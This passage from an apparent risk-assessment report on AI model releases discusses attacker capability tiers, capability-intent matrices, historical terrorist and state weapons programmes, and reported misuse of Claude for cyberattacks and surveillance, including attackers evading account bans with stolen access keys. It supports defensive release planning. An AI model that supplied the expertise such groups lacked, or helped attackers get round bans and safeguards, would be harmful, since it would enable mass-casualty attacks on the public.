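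These cases establish that a few people can now run large campaigns with AI. They can't show how often others try the same thing and fail, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical. The report also doesn't compare these campaigns with what the same attackers could do without a model. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit. But the attackers in the cyber cases used only Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so the report may understate what they could do with a more capable one.

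Guru and colleagues studied a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. An attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so skill accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. This suggests that skill has become a poor guide to how dangerous a user is. But the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. The most skilled attackers may avoid detection, and many of the least skilled may never do enough to attract attention. If both groups are missing, the correlation could look weaker than it is among all attackers.

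### Fixing the grade before the release

If a model can change an attacker's tier, two analysts can describe the same facts in opposite ways. One grades a hacker as OC2 without the model and reports that the model gives OC2 attackers a large uplift. The other counts the model as part of the hacker's resources, grades the hacker as OC3, and reports that the model gives OC3 attackers little uplift. An analyst who moved the hacker up to OC3 and then added the large uplift would count the same help twice.

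The simplest solution is to grade attackers by what they have without the new model and keep those grades fixed throughout an evaluation. Evaluators can then report what each tier could do before and after the release. The grades should include help from models that are already available, as the baseline for marginal risk does, so they will need regular updates between evaluations.

Separate grades make it easier to see which of an attacker's limits a model removes. A model can supply knowledge and do the work of extra staff, and its speed lets an impatient attacker do more in a week, but it cannot supply a laboratory or restricted materials. A release could therefore bring a lone hacker close to a criminal team while leaving a lone biologist far behind a state programme. On a single scale both would start near the bottom, and an analyst might wrongly move them up by the same amount.

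States can replace people with AI too. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a Chinese intelligence unit that shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office. That office now uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Someone who graded the unit by the size of its staff would think it had become weaker.

How long an attacker keeps the higher grade depends partly on access to the model. Anthropic could ban the accounts it caught, but some attackers continued for weeks using access keys stolen from other customers. The Next Web also describes a surveillance system that ran on local models and monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. It kept working after Anthropic banned the account involved.

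## Capability-only tiers and capability-intent matrices

Most attacker tiers are based on capabilities such as skill, money and time, and leave out whether the attacker wants to hurt anyone. Planners who include intent usually add a grade for it.

### What intent means

Intent is an actor's aim of causing a particular kind of harm. Motive is the reason behind the aim, and one motive can lead to very different aims. For example, two groups may both want a government to withdraw its troops, but one may plan to kill thousands of civilians and the other to damage empty pipelines.

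An actor can also seek a weapon before deciding to use it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* describes a manuscript by a purported member of al-Qaeda's governing council. According to the manuscript, the group's leaders first valued weapons of mass destruction as a deterrent against the United States. If so, they intended to get such weapons, but that alone does not show that they intended to use them first.

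Willingness to accept risk is separate from intent. Someone may want to cause mass deaths but give up for fear of prison or of infecting their family. Sandia's commitment grades, which cover determination and patience, are closer to this willingness than to intent.

An attacker's target matters because a model may help with only some attacks. A group that wants to kill one government's officials gains little from a model that is good at finding flaws in banking software.

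### Multiplying intent by capability

A capability-intent matrix is a table with grades of capability along one side and grades of intent along the other, so that each actor belongs in one cell. It is related to an older rule that threat equals intent times capability. The rule multiplies the two because a threat exists only when one person or organisation has both, as RAND explains in *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, a monograph on dividing security money among American cities. *Danger Zone*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, reports that the Biden administration's counterterrorism strategy also treated threat as a combination of the two.

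Multiplication makes sense when the numbers are probabilities. If a group has a 10 per cent chance of attempting an attack this year, and an attempt would have a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance of a successful attack is 2 per cent. If either figure is zero, the result is zero, as the rule requires.

Multiplying ranks for capability and intent does not give a meaningful score. On scales from 1 to 3, an actor with the lowest intent and the highest capability scores 3, even if "lowest" means no intent at all. The order of actors also depends on the arbitrary numbers used to label the grades. An actor with grade 2 for both scores 4 and outranks an actor with grades 1 and 3, who scores 3. Relabeling the top grade from 3 to 10 keeps the grades in the same order, but the second actor then scores 10 and outranks the first.

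*Danger Zone* describes a part of the US Defense Department that grades the probability and the consequences of an attack from 1 to 4 and multiplies the two grades, even though they are only ranks. Its example of a grade 1 consequence is the bombing of the warship USS Cole in 2000, which killed 17 sailors. Its example of grade 3 is the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 175 times as many people, and grade 4 is a threat to the country's existence. An unchecked threat of another Cole bombing therefore scores 4 × 1 = 4, the same as a well-contained threat to the country's existence (1 × 4). A matrix avoids this problem if planners keep the two grades separate.

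### A release in a three-by-three matrix

The next table shows how a release could change the number of actors in each cell. High intent means an actor is trying to cause mass harm, medium means it would consider doing so if the chance arose, and low means it has no such aim. Actors need at least medium capability to have a realistic chance of success. The release moves one in ten low-capability actors up to medium and leaves all other actors' capability and everyone's intent unchanged. All the numbers are invented.

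| Intent | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 → 81 | 9 → 18 | 1 → 1 |
| Medium | 900 → 810 | 90 → 180 | 10 → 10 |
| Low | 90,000 → 81,000 | 9,000 → 18,000 | 1,000 → 1,000 |

The release raises the number of actors with both high intent and at least medium capability from ten to 19. All nine new ones come from the cell with high intent and low capability. Before the release, a capability-only scale puts those nine in its bottom tier, along with 90,000 actors who do not aim to cause mass harm. A planner who concentrated on the top tier would study 1,011 actors, of whom only one wants to cause mass harm and none gains anything from the release.

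A capability-only count can also make a release look far worse than it is. The number of actors with at least medium capability rises by 9,099, but 9,000 of the added actors have low intent.

### Reasons to leave intent out

Intent is hard to observe, even for governments. Before a member of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula tried to destroy an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, American intelligence had failed to recognise that the group intended to attack the United States. According to the Combating Terrorism Center article, there had been signs of this intent, and one expert blamed how analysts interpreted them. A developer knows far less about the people who download its model. Psychologists have questionnaires for assessing violent extremists, but they can use them only after someone has identified the person to assess.

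Intent can also change quickly. Suppose that 20 groups have no interest in mass harm today, and that each has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of developing one. The chance that at least one does so within ten years is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. The developer of a closed model can respond by tightening its safeguards or withdrawing it, but published weights will still be available to the group, whatever an assessment concluded at release.

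This argument is weaker for a model that will soon be out of date, because the old weights add little if much better open models exist by the time a group turns to mass violence. A developer therefore needs to forecast intent only for the period when its release would still make a difference. That may be a year or two for general ability, but longer if later developers withhold comparable models.

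### Reasons to grade intent

An analyst who assesses only capability can tell who could cause harm but not who is likely to try. Almost no one who could misuse a dangerous model will, so counting capable people is a poor way to estimate the number of attacks.

A capability-only scale also puts the strongest states at the top, although other states can deter them from some of the worst uses of their abilities. Bain and Cirincione (2006) wrote that no state was known to have helped a terrorist group obtain biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* also found no evidence that any state had supplied such a group, and explains that a state would risk massive retaliation if its role came to light. Enemark, whose paper on biological weapons is discussed in Commentary's *Learning to Love Anthrax*, likewise thinks that a state concerned for its own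 survival would be very unlikely to trust outsiders with such a weapon.

Deterrence is a good reason to expect states to carry out fewer biological attacks than they are capable of. But it works only if the victim can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose. It doesn't stop states from hacking, since RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 serious operations a year. A planner who discounts a state's capability because of deterrence should therefore do so separately for each kind of harm.

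The discount for deterrence also belongs in the grade for intent. A state that holds back because it fears retaliation still has its scientists and equipment, and might use them if it thought its government was about to fall. Lowering its capability grade would hide that possibility.

A release could also weaken deterrence. If only three states can carry out a certain kind of attack, the victim has three suspects, but if a published model lets 50 criminal groups do it as well, a state can more plausibly deny responsibility. This matters more for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, because a biological attacker still needs people and a laboratory that investigators might find.

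### Using more than one estimate of intent

Planners can account for intent even when they are uncertain about it. RAND's monograph calls threat probably the largest source of uncertainty in estimating terrorism risk, because threat depends on attackers' goals and motives as well as their abilities. It recommends calculating the risk under several assumptions and choosing a policy that avoids the worst mistakes.

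A release decision could work the same way. Suppose that publishing a model would bring benefits worth $20 million a year, but would also cause $5 million of harm if few attackers wanted to misuse it, $15 million if a moderate number did, and $60 million if many did. Publishing would be better than withholding by $15 million in the first case and $5 million in the second, but worse by $40 million in the third. A board that wanted to limit its largest possible mistake would withhold the model, because wrongly withholding it would cost at most $15 million, while wrongly publishing it could cost $40 million.

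If the harm in the third case were only $30 million, publishing would be a mistake of at most $10 million, and the board would publish. The board could reach either decision without agreeing on which case was true, but it would still have to agree on which cases were plausible. Someone who wanted a particular answer could add an extreme case to get it.

If a release looks safe, or dangerous, under every plausible estimate of intent, the developer does not need a better estimate. Similarly, when RAND changed its assumptions about the threat from weapons of mass destruction, the distribution of risk among American cities did not change much.

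### Whether skill and intent are independent

The matrix above assumes that intent and capability are unrelated. In every row, 90 per cent of actors start with low capability, 9 per cent with medium and 1 per cent with high. Real actors probably do not follow this pattern.

Intent can lead to capability because people who want to carry out an attack look for the means. RAND's *Terrorism Net Assessment* contrasts large, concentrated groups, which have had both the intent and the ability to do great harm, with scattered individuals, who tend to have less of both. *Danger Zone* cites a study of nearly 400 terrorist groups in which attacks led to growth and growth led to more frequent attacks. Among organised groups, high intent and high capability may therefore occur together more often than the matrix implies.

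Among individuals, training may screen out dangerous people. A microbiologist spends years among colleagues who might notice disturbing behaviour, and has a career to lose. People set on violence may also lack the patience for a doctorate. If so, the good record of trained biologists is a poor guide to what untrained people would do with similar abilities.

Suppose that one in 100,000 trained biologists wants to cause mass harm. Among 10,000 trained biologists, the expected number who want to do so is 0.1. If a model then gives similar abilities to 10,000 people without that training, and one in 10,000 of them wants to cause mass harm, the expected number rises by 1. The number of capable people has doubled, but the expected number of them who want to cause mass harm has risen elevenfold, from 0.1 to 1.1.

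When al-Qaeda looked for scientists, some agreed to help and one refused. The Combating Terrorism Center article describes how Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, worked on the group's anthrax programme until its leaders dismissed him. His successor was Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a science degree. After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan, Sufaat approached an associate's relative, who worked in microbiology at an Indonesian institute, but the man refused to help. Three cases are too few to show how often scientists refuse, but they show that scientific training does not screen out everyone willing to help such a group.

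They also show that a group's intent and its skill can come from different people. A violent group without scientists has to persuade one to join, and any scientist it approaches may refuse or report it to the police. A downloaded model without safeguards will do neither, so a release could remove part of this obstacle, although the group would still need somebody to do the laboratory work.

### Whether an easy method attracts attackers

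A release might also raise intent by making an attack look easier. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, calculate the expected harm from terrorism as the attempt rate times the success rate times the severity. They judge that AI help with planning would probably raise both the attempt rate and the success rate, but they expect skills that fighters bring back from war zones to raise the success rate and not the attempt rate. They warn readers not to infer from these judgements about direction that the effects are large.

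In the matrix, the release gave medium capability to 90 actors with medium intent. If one in ten of them decided to attack because success now seemed possible, nine more actors would have both high intent and enough capability, raising the total from 19 to 28. This indirect effect would be as large as the direct one.

The best-known evidence that perceived ease can attract attackers is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent to al-Qaeda's military chief on 15 April 1999. Leitenberg (2006), an expert on biological weapons, cites it to argue that exaggerated warnings about bioterrorism were almost certainly the main cause of terrorists' interest in such weapons.

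The Combating Terrorism Center article quotes more of the message, taking it from a 2004 article by Alan Cullison, a journalist who had bought the computer containing it in Kabul. In the message, al-Zawahiri summarised a book for his colleague. He wrote that al-Qaeda had learned of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning that they were simple to make from easily available materials. He added that they could be as destructive as nuclear weapons and were difficult to defend against. The programme began the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, which suggests that its founders expected the work to be cheap.

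The text supports part of Leitenberg's claim. Al-Zawahiri credits Western warnings with drawing al-Qaeda's attention to these weapons, and he mentions that they are easy to make as well as powerful. One possible source is a November 1997 television appearance in which the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington.

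But the message does not show that warnings gave al-Qaeda its wish to kill large numbers of people. Bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, and from the early 1990s al-Qaeda had a committee for them. Harmouch (2026) describes the group's interest as a longstanding ambition. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, instead traced it to Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo. These accounts are consistent if al-Qaeda already wanted to cause mass harm and the warnings drew its attention to one more way of doing it.

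Evidence of imitation in other attacks is mixed. *Danger Zone* cites research in which deadly vehicle attacks seemed to produce a surge of imitations, and a study that found no clear sign of imitation among suicide attacks. Driving into a crowd takes almost no preparation, so it may attract people who would never have planned anything harder.

An announcement about a model's dangers can therefore attract attackers even if the model would barely help them. Developers still need to warn governments and defenders, but they can do so without telling the public that an attack has become easy. The risk exists for closed models too, but if the model is open, anyone the warning attracts can download the weights and try.

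### Intent inside capability scores

Scales meant to measure only capability often include some intent. The title of RAND's OC5 refers to "top-priority" operations, so it differs from OC4 partly in how much a state wants the result. G42's policy, one of the developers' policies in Zhang's survey, refers to a "determined actor", which describes commitment more than skill.

RAND's table of feasibility scores for stealing model weights is the clearest example of a single number combining an attacker's ability with its willingness to attempt the theft.

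In a made-up example, a state would succeed 90 per cent of the time if it tried a certain attack but is willing to try only 30 per cent of the time. Its overall chance is 27 per cent, which gives a score of 2. A criminal group is always willing but would succeed only 30 per cent of the time, so it also scores 2. If a new model improves each attacker's ability by up to 25 percentage points, the criminals reach 55 per cent and a score of 3. The state stays at 2 because its willingness limits its overall chance to 30 per cent.

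An analyst with only the two original scores could not have predicted this difference. For a release decision, experts should therefore estimate an attacker's ability and willingness separately. The change in ability then shows what the model adds, and evaluators can revise the willingness estimate when a war, a new leader or fear of retaliation makes the attacker more or less willing to act.

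## Attackers whose results did not match their resources

If tiers based on resources are a good guide to results, a willing attacker with plenty of money and staff should do more damage than one with little of either. The table tests this on nine cases. The costs of the nerve gas programme and the September 11 attacks are Zhang's estimates, in 2026 dollars. Most of the casualty figures come from official investigations, and the death counts exclude the attackers.

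| Case | People and skills | Money and time | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan, 1990–95 | About a dozen leaders, including trained scientists, in a cult of about 10,000 | About $69 million for nerve gas alone; about five years | Its own laboratories and factories | 13 dead in the Tokyo attack; no known human casualties from biological weapons |
| Soviet biological programme, 1920s–1992 | Tens of thousands of staff at its peak | Probably billions of dollars; over 60 years | State institutes, factories and test sites | Weapons, but no confirmed use in war; over 60 dead in a 1979 accident |
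| Iraqi biological programme, 1974–91 | A small core of scientists with support staff | State funding; on and off for 17 years | State laboratories and foreign suppliers | Filled bombs and warheads, but never used them |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | 19 hijackers, four trained as pilots, backed by al-Qaeda | About $900,000; over two years | Bought tickets as passengers | 2,977 dead |
| Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | Two army veterans | A few thousand dollars; about seven months | A public street | 168 dead |
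| Norway attacks, 2011 | One man | His own savings and credit; years, by his account | A public street, then a youth camp where he posed as a policeman | 77 dead |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | One army microbiologist, according to the FBI | Very little money; probably weeks | Authorised use of a government laboratory | 5 dead, 17 ill |
| Rajneeshee poisonings, Oregon, 1984 | A small circle, including a nurse, in a commune of thousands | Little direct cost; months | The commune's licensed medical laboratory; restaurants open to anyone | 751 ill, none dead |
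| Lapsus$, 2021–22 | A loose group of hackers, several of them teenagers | Spending unknown; about a year | Stolen logins, deceived staff and paid insiders | Data stolen from leading technology companies |

Aum Shinrikyo spent about 77 times as much on nerve gas as the September 11 attackers spent on their whole plot, but its two main gas attacks killed less than one per cent as many people. The Oklahoma City bombers spent far less than either group and killed about eight times as many people as those two gas attacks.

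Some of these mismatches are smaller than they look. The $900,000 figure for September 11 excludes the training camps and the network al-Qaeda had already built, just as RAND's budgets exclude tools an attacker already owns. The Soviet and Iraqi governments never ordered a biological attack, so the lack of casualties is weak evidence of what their weapons could have done. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley instead compares what the two programmes produced with the time, staff and money they used, and finds the results poor.

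### Aum's two weapons programmes

Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that his followers should hasten the end of the world. For *Aum Shinrikyo*, a Center for a New American Security report, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) interviewed former leaders of the cult about its weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises what they learned about the biological programme, which the Japanese authorities had largely neglected because it hurt nobody.

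The head of that programme had done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult was willing to spend millions of dollars and kept trying for years after its first failures. But Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained an organism that could do serious harm.

The chemical programme did much better. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* reports that the Tokyo subway attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, though other counts of the injured are lower. Danzig's explanation, in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), is that growing bacteria takes practice, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

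Aum's scientists were less qualified than their degrees suggested. The head of the biological programme had studied viruses but lacked practical experience with bacteria, which the cult was trying to grow. An analyst who rated Aum highly for "trained scientists" would have been right about chemistry but wrong about biology, even though the same leaders backed both programmes with much of the same money.

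### Management and missing experts

Aum's leaders used their biological product despite good evidence that it was harmless. Their own tests showed no effect, and a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but did not become ill. The cult also looked into plasma guns and earthquake machines, and bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied its chemical and nuclear work, blame fantastical thinking, self-imposed ideological constraints and a capricious leadership.

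Ouagrham-Gormley finds that states suffer from bad management too. She argues that how a weapons programme organises its work, and how its scientists get on with each other and their managers, matters about as much as its equipment. In one of her examples, a Soviet factory could not follow written instructions without help from the weapon's designers. More money would have solved that problem only if managers had spent it on bringing the factory's staff and the designers together.

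A model could have helped Aum's scientists interpret their test results. It probably could not have made Asahara listen, and flattering output might have encouraged his worst ideas. A model is more likely to help a small team that checks its results and changes its plans, though such a team also needs less help.

*Ultimate Fears*, a chapter in a book on crime and terrorism, says instead that Aum failed because it could not recruit Russian scientists in the last years of the Soviet Union. If so, a model might have supplied some of the missing expertise, though not the practical skill of experienced weapons scientists.

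Expert advice at one stage might not have been enough, because every stage of the risk chain has to succeed. Bleek describes several other obstacles, each of which would probably have stopped Aum even if it had overcome the earlier ones.

### What secrecy costs

*A Basic Model Explaining Terrorist Group Organizational Structure* (Kilberg, 2012) argues that a terrorist group's structure reflects the often competing needs to stay safe from the authorities and to work efficiently. Aum gave up much of its efficiency for safety. It avoided legitimate suppliers of biological material for fear that someone could trace an order. In autumn 1990, police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Expecting a raid, the cult dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police did not know about.

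The Norwegian attacker, Anders Behring Breivik, worked alone, so no accomplice could inform on him. Working alone also limited what he could attempt, but he could carry out his plan without help.

A private copy of an open-weight model could make secrecy easier by letting a group get advice without alerting outsiders. But it could not hide purchases, a building or the smell that led Aum's neighbours to complain in 1993.

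### Simple means

The attackers in Oklahoma City and Norway each used a vehicle bomb, and the Norwegian also used guns. The September 11 attackers used hijacked aircraft, so none of these attackers had to invent a weapon. Stratfor, a private intelligence firm, concludes from Aum's record that guns and explosives remain far cheaper and more effective for killing many people. Some groups choose exotic weapons anyway, so a planner who assumes that rich groups choose the most effective weapon will overestimate some of them.

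A model would have added little to the simple attacks, since the attackers already had the skills they needed or could get them from ordinary training. It might do more harm if its advice led an over-ambitious group to abandon a hopeless project for a simpler one. Researchers who test for uplift rarely check for this, because they usually assign the task and measure how well participants do it.

### Insiders and others with access

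The anthrax letters are the clearest case of access making up for a lack of money and staff, if the FBI identified the right man. The FBI closed its investigation in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army research institute, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Congress's audit office later criticised parts of the FBI's scientific testing, and some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have done the work unnoticed.

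If Ivins was responsible, an attacker with almost no budget killed five people with a biological weapon, which Aum never managed. If he was not, nobody knows how much money or help the attacker had, so the case is not evidence that access made up for a lack of either. Analysts who cite the letters as proof of what a lone insider can do should therefore mention the dispute.

The Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, wanted to win a county election by making other voters too ill to vote. Their commune ran a medical clinic with a licensed laboratory, which gave it a lawful reason to keep bacteria. Members tested the plan by contaminating food at local restaurants, and 751 people fell ill. Investigators took about a year to establish that the poisoning was deliberate. The group caused this many illnesses with less money than Aum and far more modest aims.

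A model could not have supplied the access in either case. It would probably have added little knowledge, since Ivins was an expert on anthrax and the Rajneeshees had a nurse.

The hacking group Lapsus$ got into well-defended companies with mostly simple methods, such as deceiving help desks, buying stolen logins and bribing employees, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2023 report. RAND gives bribery at most a 20 per cent chance of success at OC2, the tier where a few skilled teenagers like those in Lapsus$ would probably belong. But a low chance at each company matters less to a group that can try many and does not care which one it enters.

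Models can write convincing messages and imitate voices, so they could help a group like Lapsus$ deceive more people. But Lapsus$ also advertised openly for corrupt employees, and models would not have made it bold enough to do that.

### Weak defences and luck

An attacker's success also depends on the target. In 2001 airlines trained their crews to cooperate with hijackers, because earlier hijackers had usually wanted ransom or a change of course. This defence failed on three of the four flights hijacked on 11 September. Passengers on the fourth learned by phone what had happened to the other planes and fought back, and the plane crashed in a field short of its target. The hijackers on all four planes had the same kind of training and money, but the defence had changed within about an hour.

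Norway's official inquiry concluded that carrying out existing security plans properly could have prevented the Oslo bombing, and that the police could have stopped the gunman earlier. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the companies most resilient to Lapsus$ had mature, layered defences. But weak defences did not always lead to a successful attack. Japanese police collected samples after Aum's neighbours complained but did not test them until 1995, and the cult's biological attacks failed anyway.

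A model can help both attackers and defenders find weak points, especially in software. Which side acts first depends on the target's staff and budget, which attacker tiers don't measure.

Luck is harder to separate from the other explanations. In 1993 a small group exploded a truck bomb under the World Trade Center, hoping to bring down the towers, and killed six people. Two years later, the Oklahoma City bombers killed 168 with broadly similar means. The buildings and bomb placement differed, so chance was not the only cause, but ranking the attackers by money or people would not have predicted the difference. An AI model cannot make a single attempt lucky, but if it reduces the resources each attempt takes, as it can in hacking, an attacker can try more often and needs less luck each time.

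### Cases chosen because they surprise

One objection is that analysts remember these cases because the results were surprising. They rarely write about a group with no money that achieved nothing or a well-funded army that won a battle, because those results are expected.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading such a selection can be. Suppose 900 attackers have few resources and a 1 per cent chance of success, while 100 have many resources and a 20 per cent chance. On average, nine weak attackers succeed and 80 strong ones fail, so 89 results are surprising and the other 911 are what the attackers' resources would suggest. A table like the one above, with nine cases chosen from those 89, could suggest that resources hardly matter, although they raise the chance of success twentyfold.

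The reaction to Aum's attacks shows how one striking case can distort expectations. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures and political scientists then predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. Nothing on the scale they feared happened in the next 25 years. They had treated a rare success as the start of a trend. Analysts who treat Aum's biological failure as typical may instead underestimate the threat.

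A fair sample would define who counts as an attacker and include everyone who fits, whatever the result. It would need to cover plots that police stopped, projects that groups quietly abandoned, and groups that had the means to attack but never tried. Researchers would have to record each attacker's resources before learning the outcome, since people tend to see more skill in attackers they know succeeded. They would also have to compare similar attacks, rather than judge a bombing and a data theft by the same measure of success.

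Bleek counts only two known efforts outside government to make biological weapons and spread them through the air, Aum Shinrikyo's and the anthrax letters. Whatever their outcomes, two cases are too few to estimate how much money or staff helps. Secret state programmes and abandoned plots are probably the hardest cases to find.

### Size and lethality across terrorist groups

Researchers have far more data on ordinary terrorism. Asal and Rethemeyer (2008), in *The Nature of the Beast*, used a database of attacks to test which features of a terrorist organisation predict its lethality. Larger organisations were more lethal. Ideology, control of territory and connections with other groups also predicted lethality, but state sponsorship and the organisation's age did not.

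This supports tiers based on headcount more than tiers based on general backing. One would expect a state sponsor's money, training and weapons to make a group deadlier, but sponsors may also restrain their clients, which could hide the effect of the extra resources.

In *Dilettantes, Ideologues, and the Weak* (2008), the same researchers found that larger groups and those with more allies were more likely to kill anyone at all. Larger size is therefore associated both with using lethal violence and with using more of it.

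But a group can kill more people by attacking more often or by killing more in each attack. Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, examined these separately, using some of the same data. They had rough size estimates for 381 groups, only 161 of which carried out a deadly attack between 1998 and 2005. Larger groups attacked more often, but after accounting for attack frequency, the researchers found no significant link between a group's size and its deadliest attack.

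Clauset and Gleditsch also found that groups attacked more often as they gained experience, but their attacks did not become deadlier. In a larger set of 910 groups, the median wait before the next attack fell from 124 days after the first attack to 21 days after the twenty-fifth. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, compared with 5.1 for deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100. Clauset and Gleditsch conclude that the larger groups Asal and Rethemeyer studied were deadlier mainly because they attacked more often, and that a very severe attack is as likely to come from a small organisation as from a large one.

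The second conclusion is less certain than the first. The regression on size covers only the 80 groups with at least two deadly attacks, and experts had estimated their sizes only to the nearest factor of ten. A group whose worst attack killed ten times as many people had about 1.4 times the odds of being in a higher size class, with a 95 per cent range from roughly 0.7 to 2.9. The data are compatible with either no link or a moderate link between a group's size and the death toll of its worst attack. They also cover mostly guns, bombs and similar weapons, and a biological attack may depend more on a large team.

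If the finding is right, it changes which attackers a planner should watch. Suppose 200 small groups make one attack a year each, five large groups make 20 each, and every attack has the same slight chance of becoming a catastrophe. Each large group is then 20 times as dangerous as a small one, but the small groups make 200 of the 300 attacks and so account for two-thirds of the risk. A tier based on headcount would correctly identify the large groups as the most dangerous individually, but it would leave out the small groups that together pose most of the risk.

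Clauset and Gleditsch think large groups attack more often because people have to plan each attack, and more people can plan several at once. They expected headcount to limit cyberattacks less, but doubted that even those could be mass-produced "without advances in general artificial intelligence". Anthropic's account of the lone criminal who used AI to target at least 17 organisations suggests that AI is already weakening this limit. If so, headcount would predict even less about an attacker's results.

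### How far the cases count against tiers

The nine cases are weak evidence against tiers as such. In biology, the Soviet and Iraqi programmes performed badly for their size, but both made weapons, while Aum, with its smaller budget, did not, which is the order a resource scale would predict. Asal and Rethemeyer's results also suggest that size is a useful indicator of total harm across many groups, and a few surprising cases cannot overturn that pattern.

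The cases are much stronger evidence against using money and headcount to predict the result of a single attack. They show that people with little of either can cause great harm, which is reason enough to reject a rule that ignores everyone below some budget. Such a rule would have missed the attackers in Oklahoma City and Norway, and the anthrax mailer if the FBI was right.

Grading knowledge and access separately would capture some of what a budget leaves out. On Zhang's scale, an army microbiologist would have the lowest grades for money and organisation but a high one for knowledge, and his laboratory pass would raise his grade for infrastructure. The partial order would then rank him neither above nor below Aum, which is more accurate than placing him far below it. But none of Zhang's grades would have recorded that Asahara ignored failed tests, and no description of the hijackers could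 have included how the passengers would respond.

Aum's biological programme is probably the most worrying of these cases for deciding whether to release a model, because the group had money, staff and patience but lacked expertise that a model might partly supply. The attackers who did the most damage with the least money already knew enough to carry out their plans.

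## How terrorist and criminal groups adopt new technology

Attacker tiers describe a group's resources at one moment, but groups with the same resources can differ in whether they adopt a new tool and how well they use it. Suppose 100 violent groups can download a model, 20 use it to plan attacks, and four use it well enough to do something they couldn't do before. An analyst who knows only the groups' resources may be able to estimate how many can download the model, but cannot tell which will use it to plan attacks or which will gain a new capability from it. Researchers who study innovation have several explanations for these differences.

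### How groups learn

Jackson (2001), in *Technology Acquisition by Terrorist Groups*, used research on how companies adopt technology to explain how terrorist groups decide what to acquire. *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), a RAND study he led, divides group learning into four processes: acquiring information, interpreting it, distributing it among members, and storing it so that it is not lost when someone leaves or dies.

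One of the study's examples is the Provisional IRA, which decided to build its own mortars as security improved at bases and police stations in Northern Ireland. It reportedly used military reference books to help design them. Early versions killed civilians and some of the IRA's own members. The group kept testing and correcting the designs, and years later it used mortars to attack the British prime minister's residence and to kill nine police officers at Newry. The books supplied explicit knowledge, which can be written down, but the group gained its tacit knowledge through years of failure. An AI model could have shortened the reading and perhaps some of the redesign, but the group would still have had to test the weapons.

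Jackson and his colleagues list eight features that affect how well a group learns: its command structure, culture, communications, stability of membership, ability to absorb new knowledge, operating environment, spending on learning, and contacts with people who have the knowledge it needs. Attacker tiers leave out most of these. But the researchers chose groups because they had learned successfully, and counted a change as learning only if it benefited the group. Their study is therefore better evidence of how successful groups learn than of how often groups try and fail.

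### Why most groups imitate

In *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, Dolnik (2007) compared Aum Shinrikyo, a Palestinian group, a Chechen suicide battalion and the Greek group 17 November to find out why some organisations innovate more than others. A later chapter, *Terrorist Innovation* (Dolnik, 2016), concludes that terrorists mostly copy and adapt, because the technologies they use are never completely new. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, also finds that groups rarely invent anything, using drones as its main example.

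Groups can learn from one another directly as well as by watching. *Sharing the Dragon's Teeth* (Cragin, Chalk and colleagues, 2007) examines 11 groups in the southern Philippines, the Palestinian territories and Colombia that had exchanged technology and knowledge. If most groups imitate others, many will ignore a new AI model until another group shows that it works. A widely reported success could then do more to spread the model's use than its release did.

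### What adoption costs an organisation

A cheap method can still be hard to adopt. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Horowitz, 2010) examines suicide bombing, for which the materials cost $150 by one estimate. The greater obstacle was organisational, because groups had to change how they recruited and trained people, and commanders who owed their position to older methods had reason to object. In the 1990s al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but it still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before it bombed two American embassies in 1998.

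Horowitz expected older groups to adopt suicide attacks less often, much as established companies struggle with technologies that upset their routines. He tested this on 233 groups that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. In his simplest model, each additional decade of age roughly halves the odds that a group used suicide attacks. In his fullest model, a strong link to al-Qaeda multiplies the odds by about six, although the 95 per cent range is wide, from 1.3 to 29.

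The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted suicide terrorism. Fatah, the main faction of the Palestine Liberation Organization, adopted it almost two decades after it first appeared, according to FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008).

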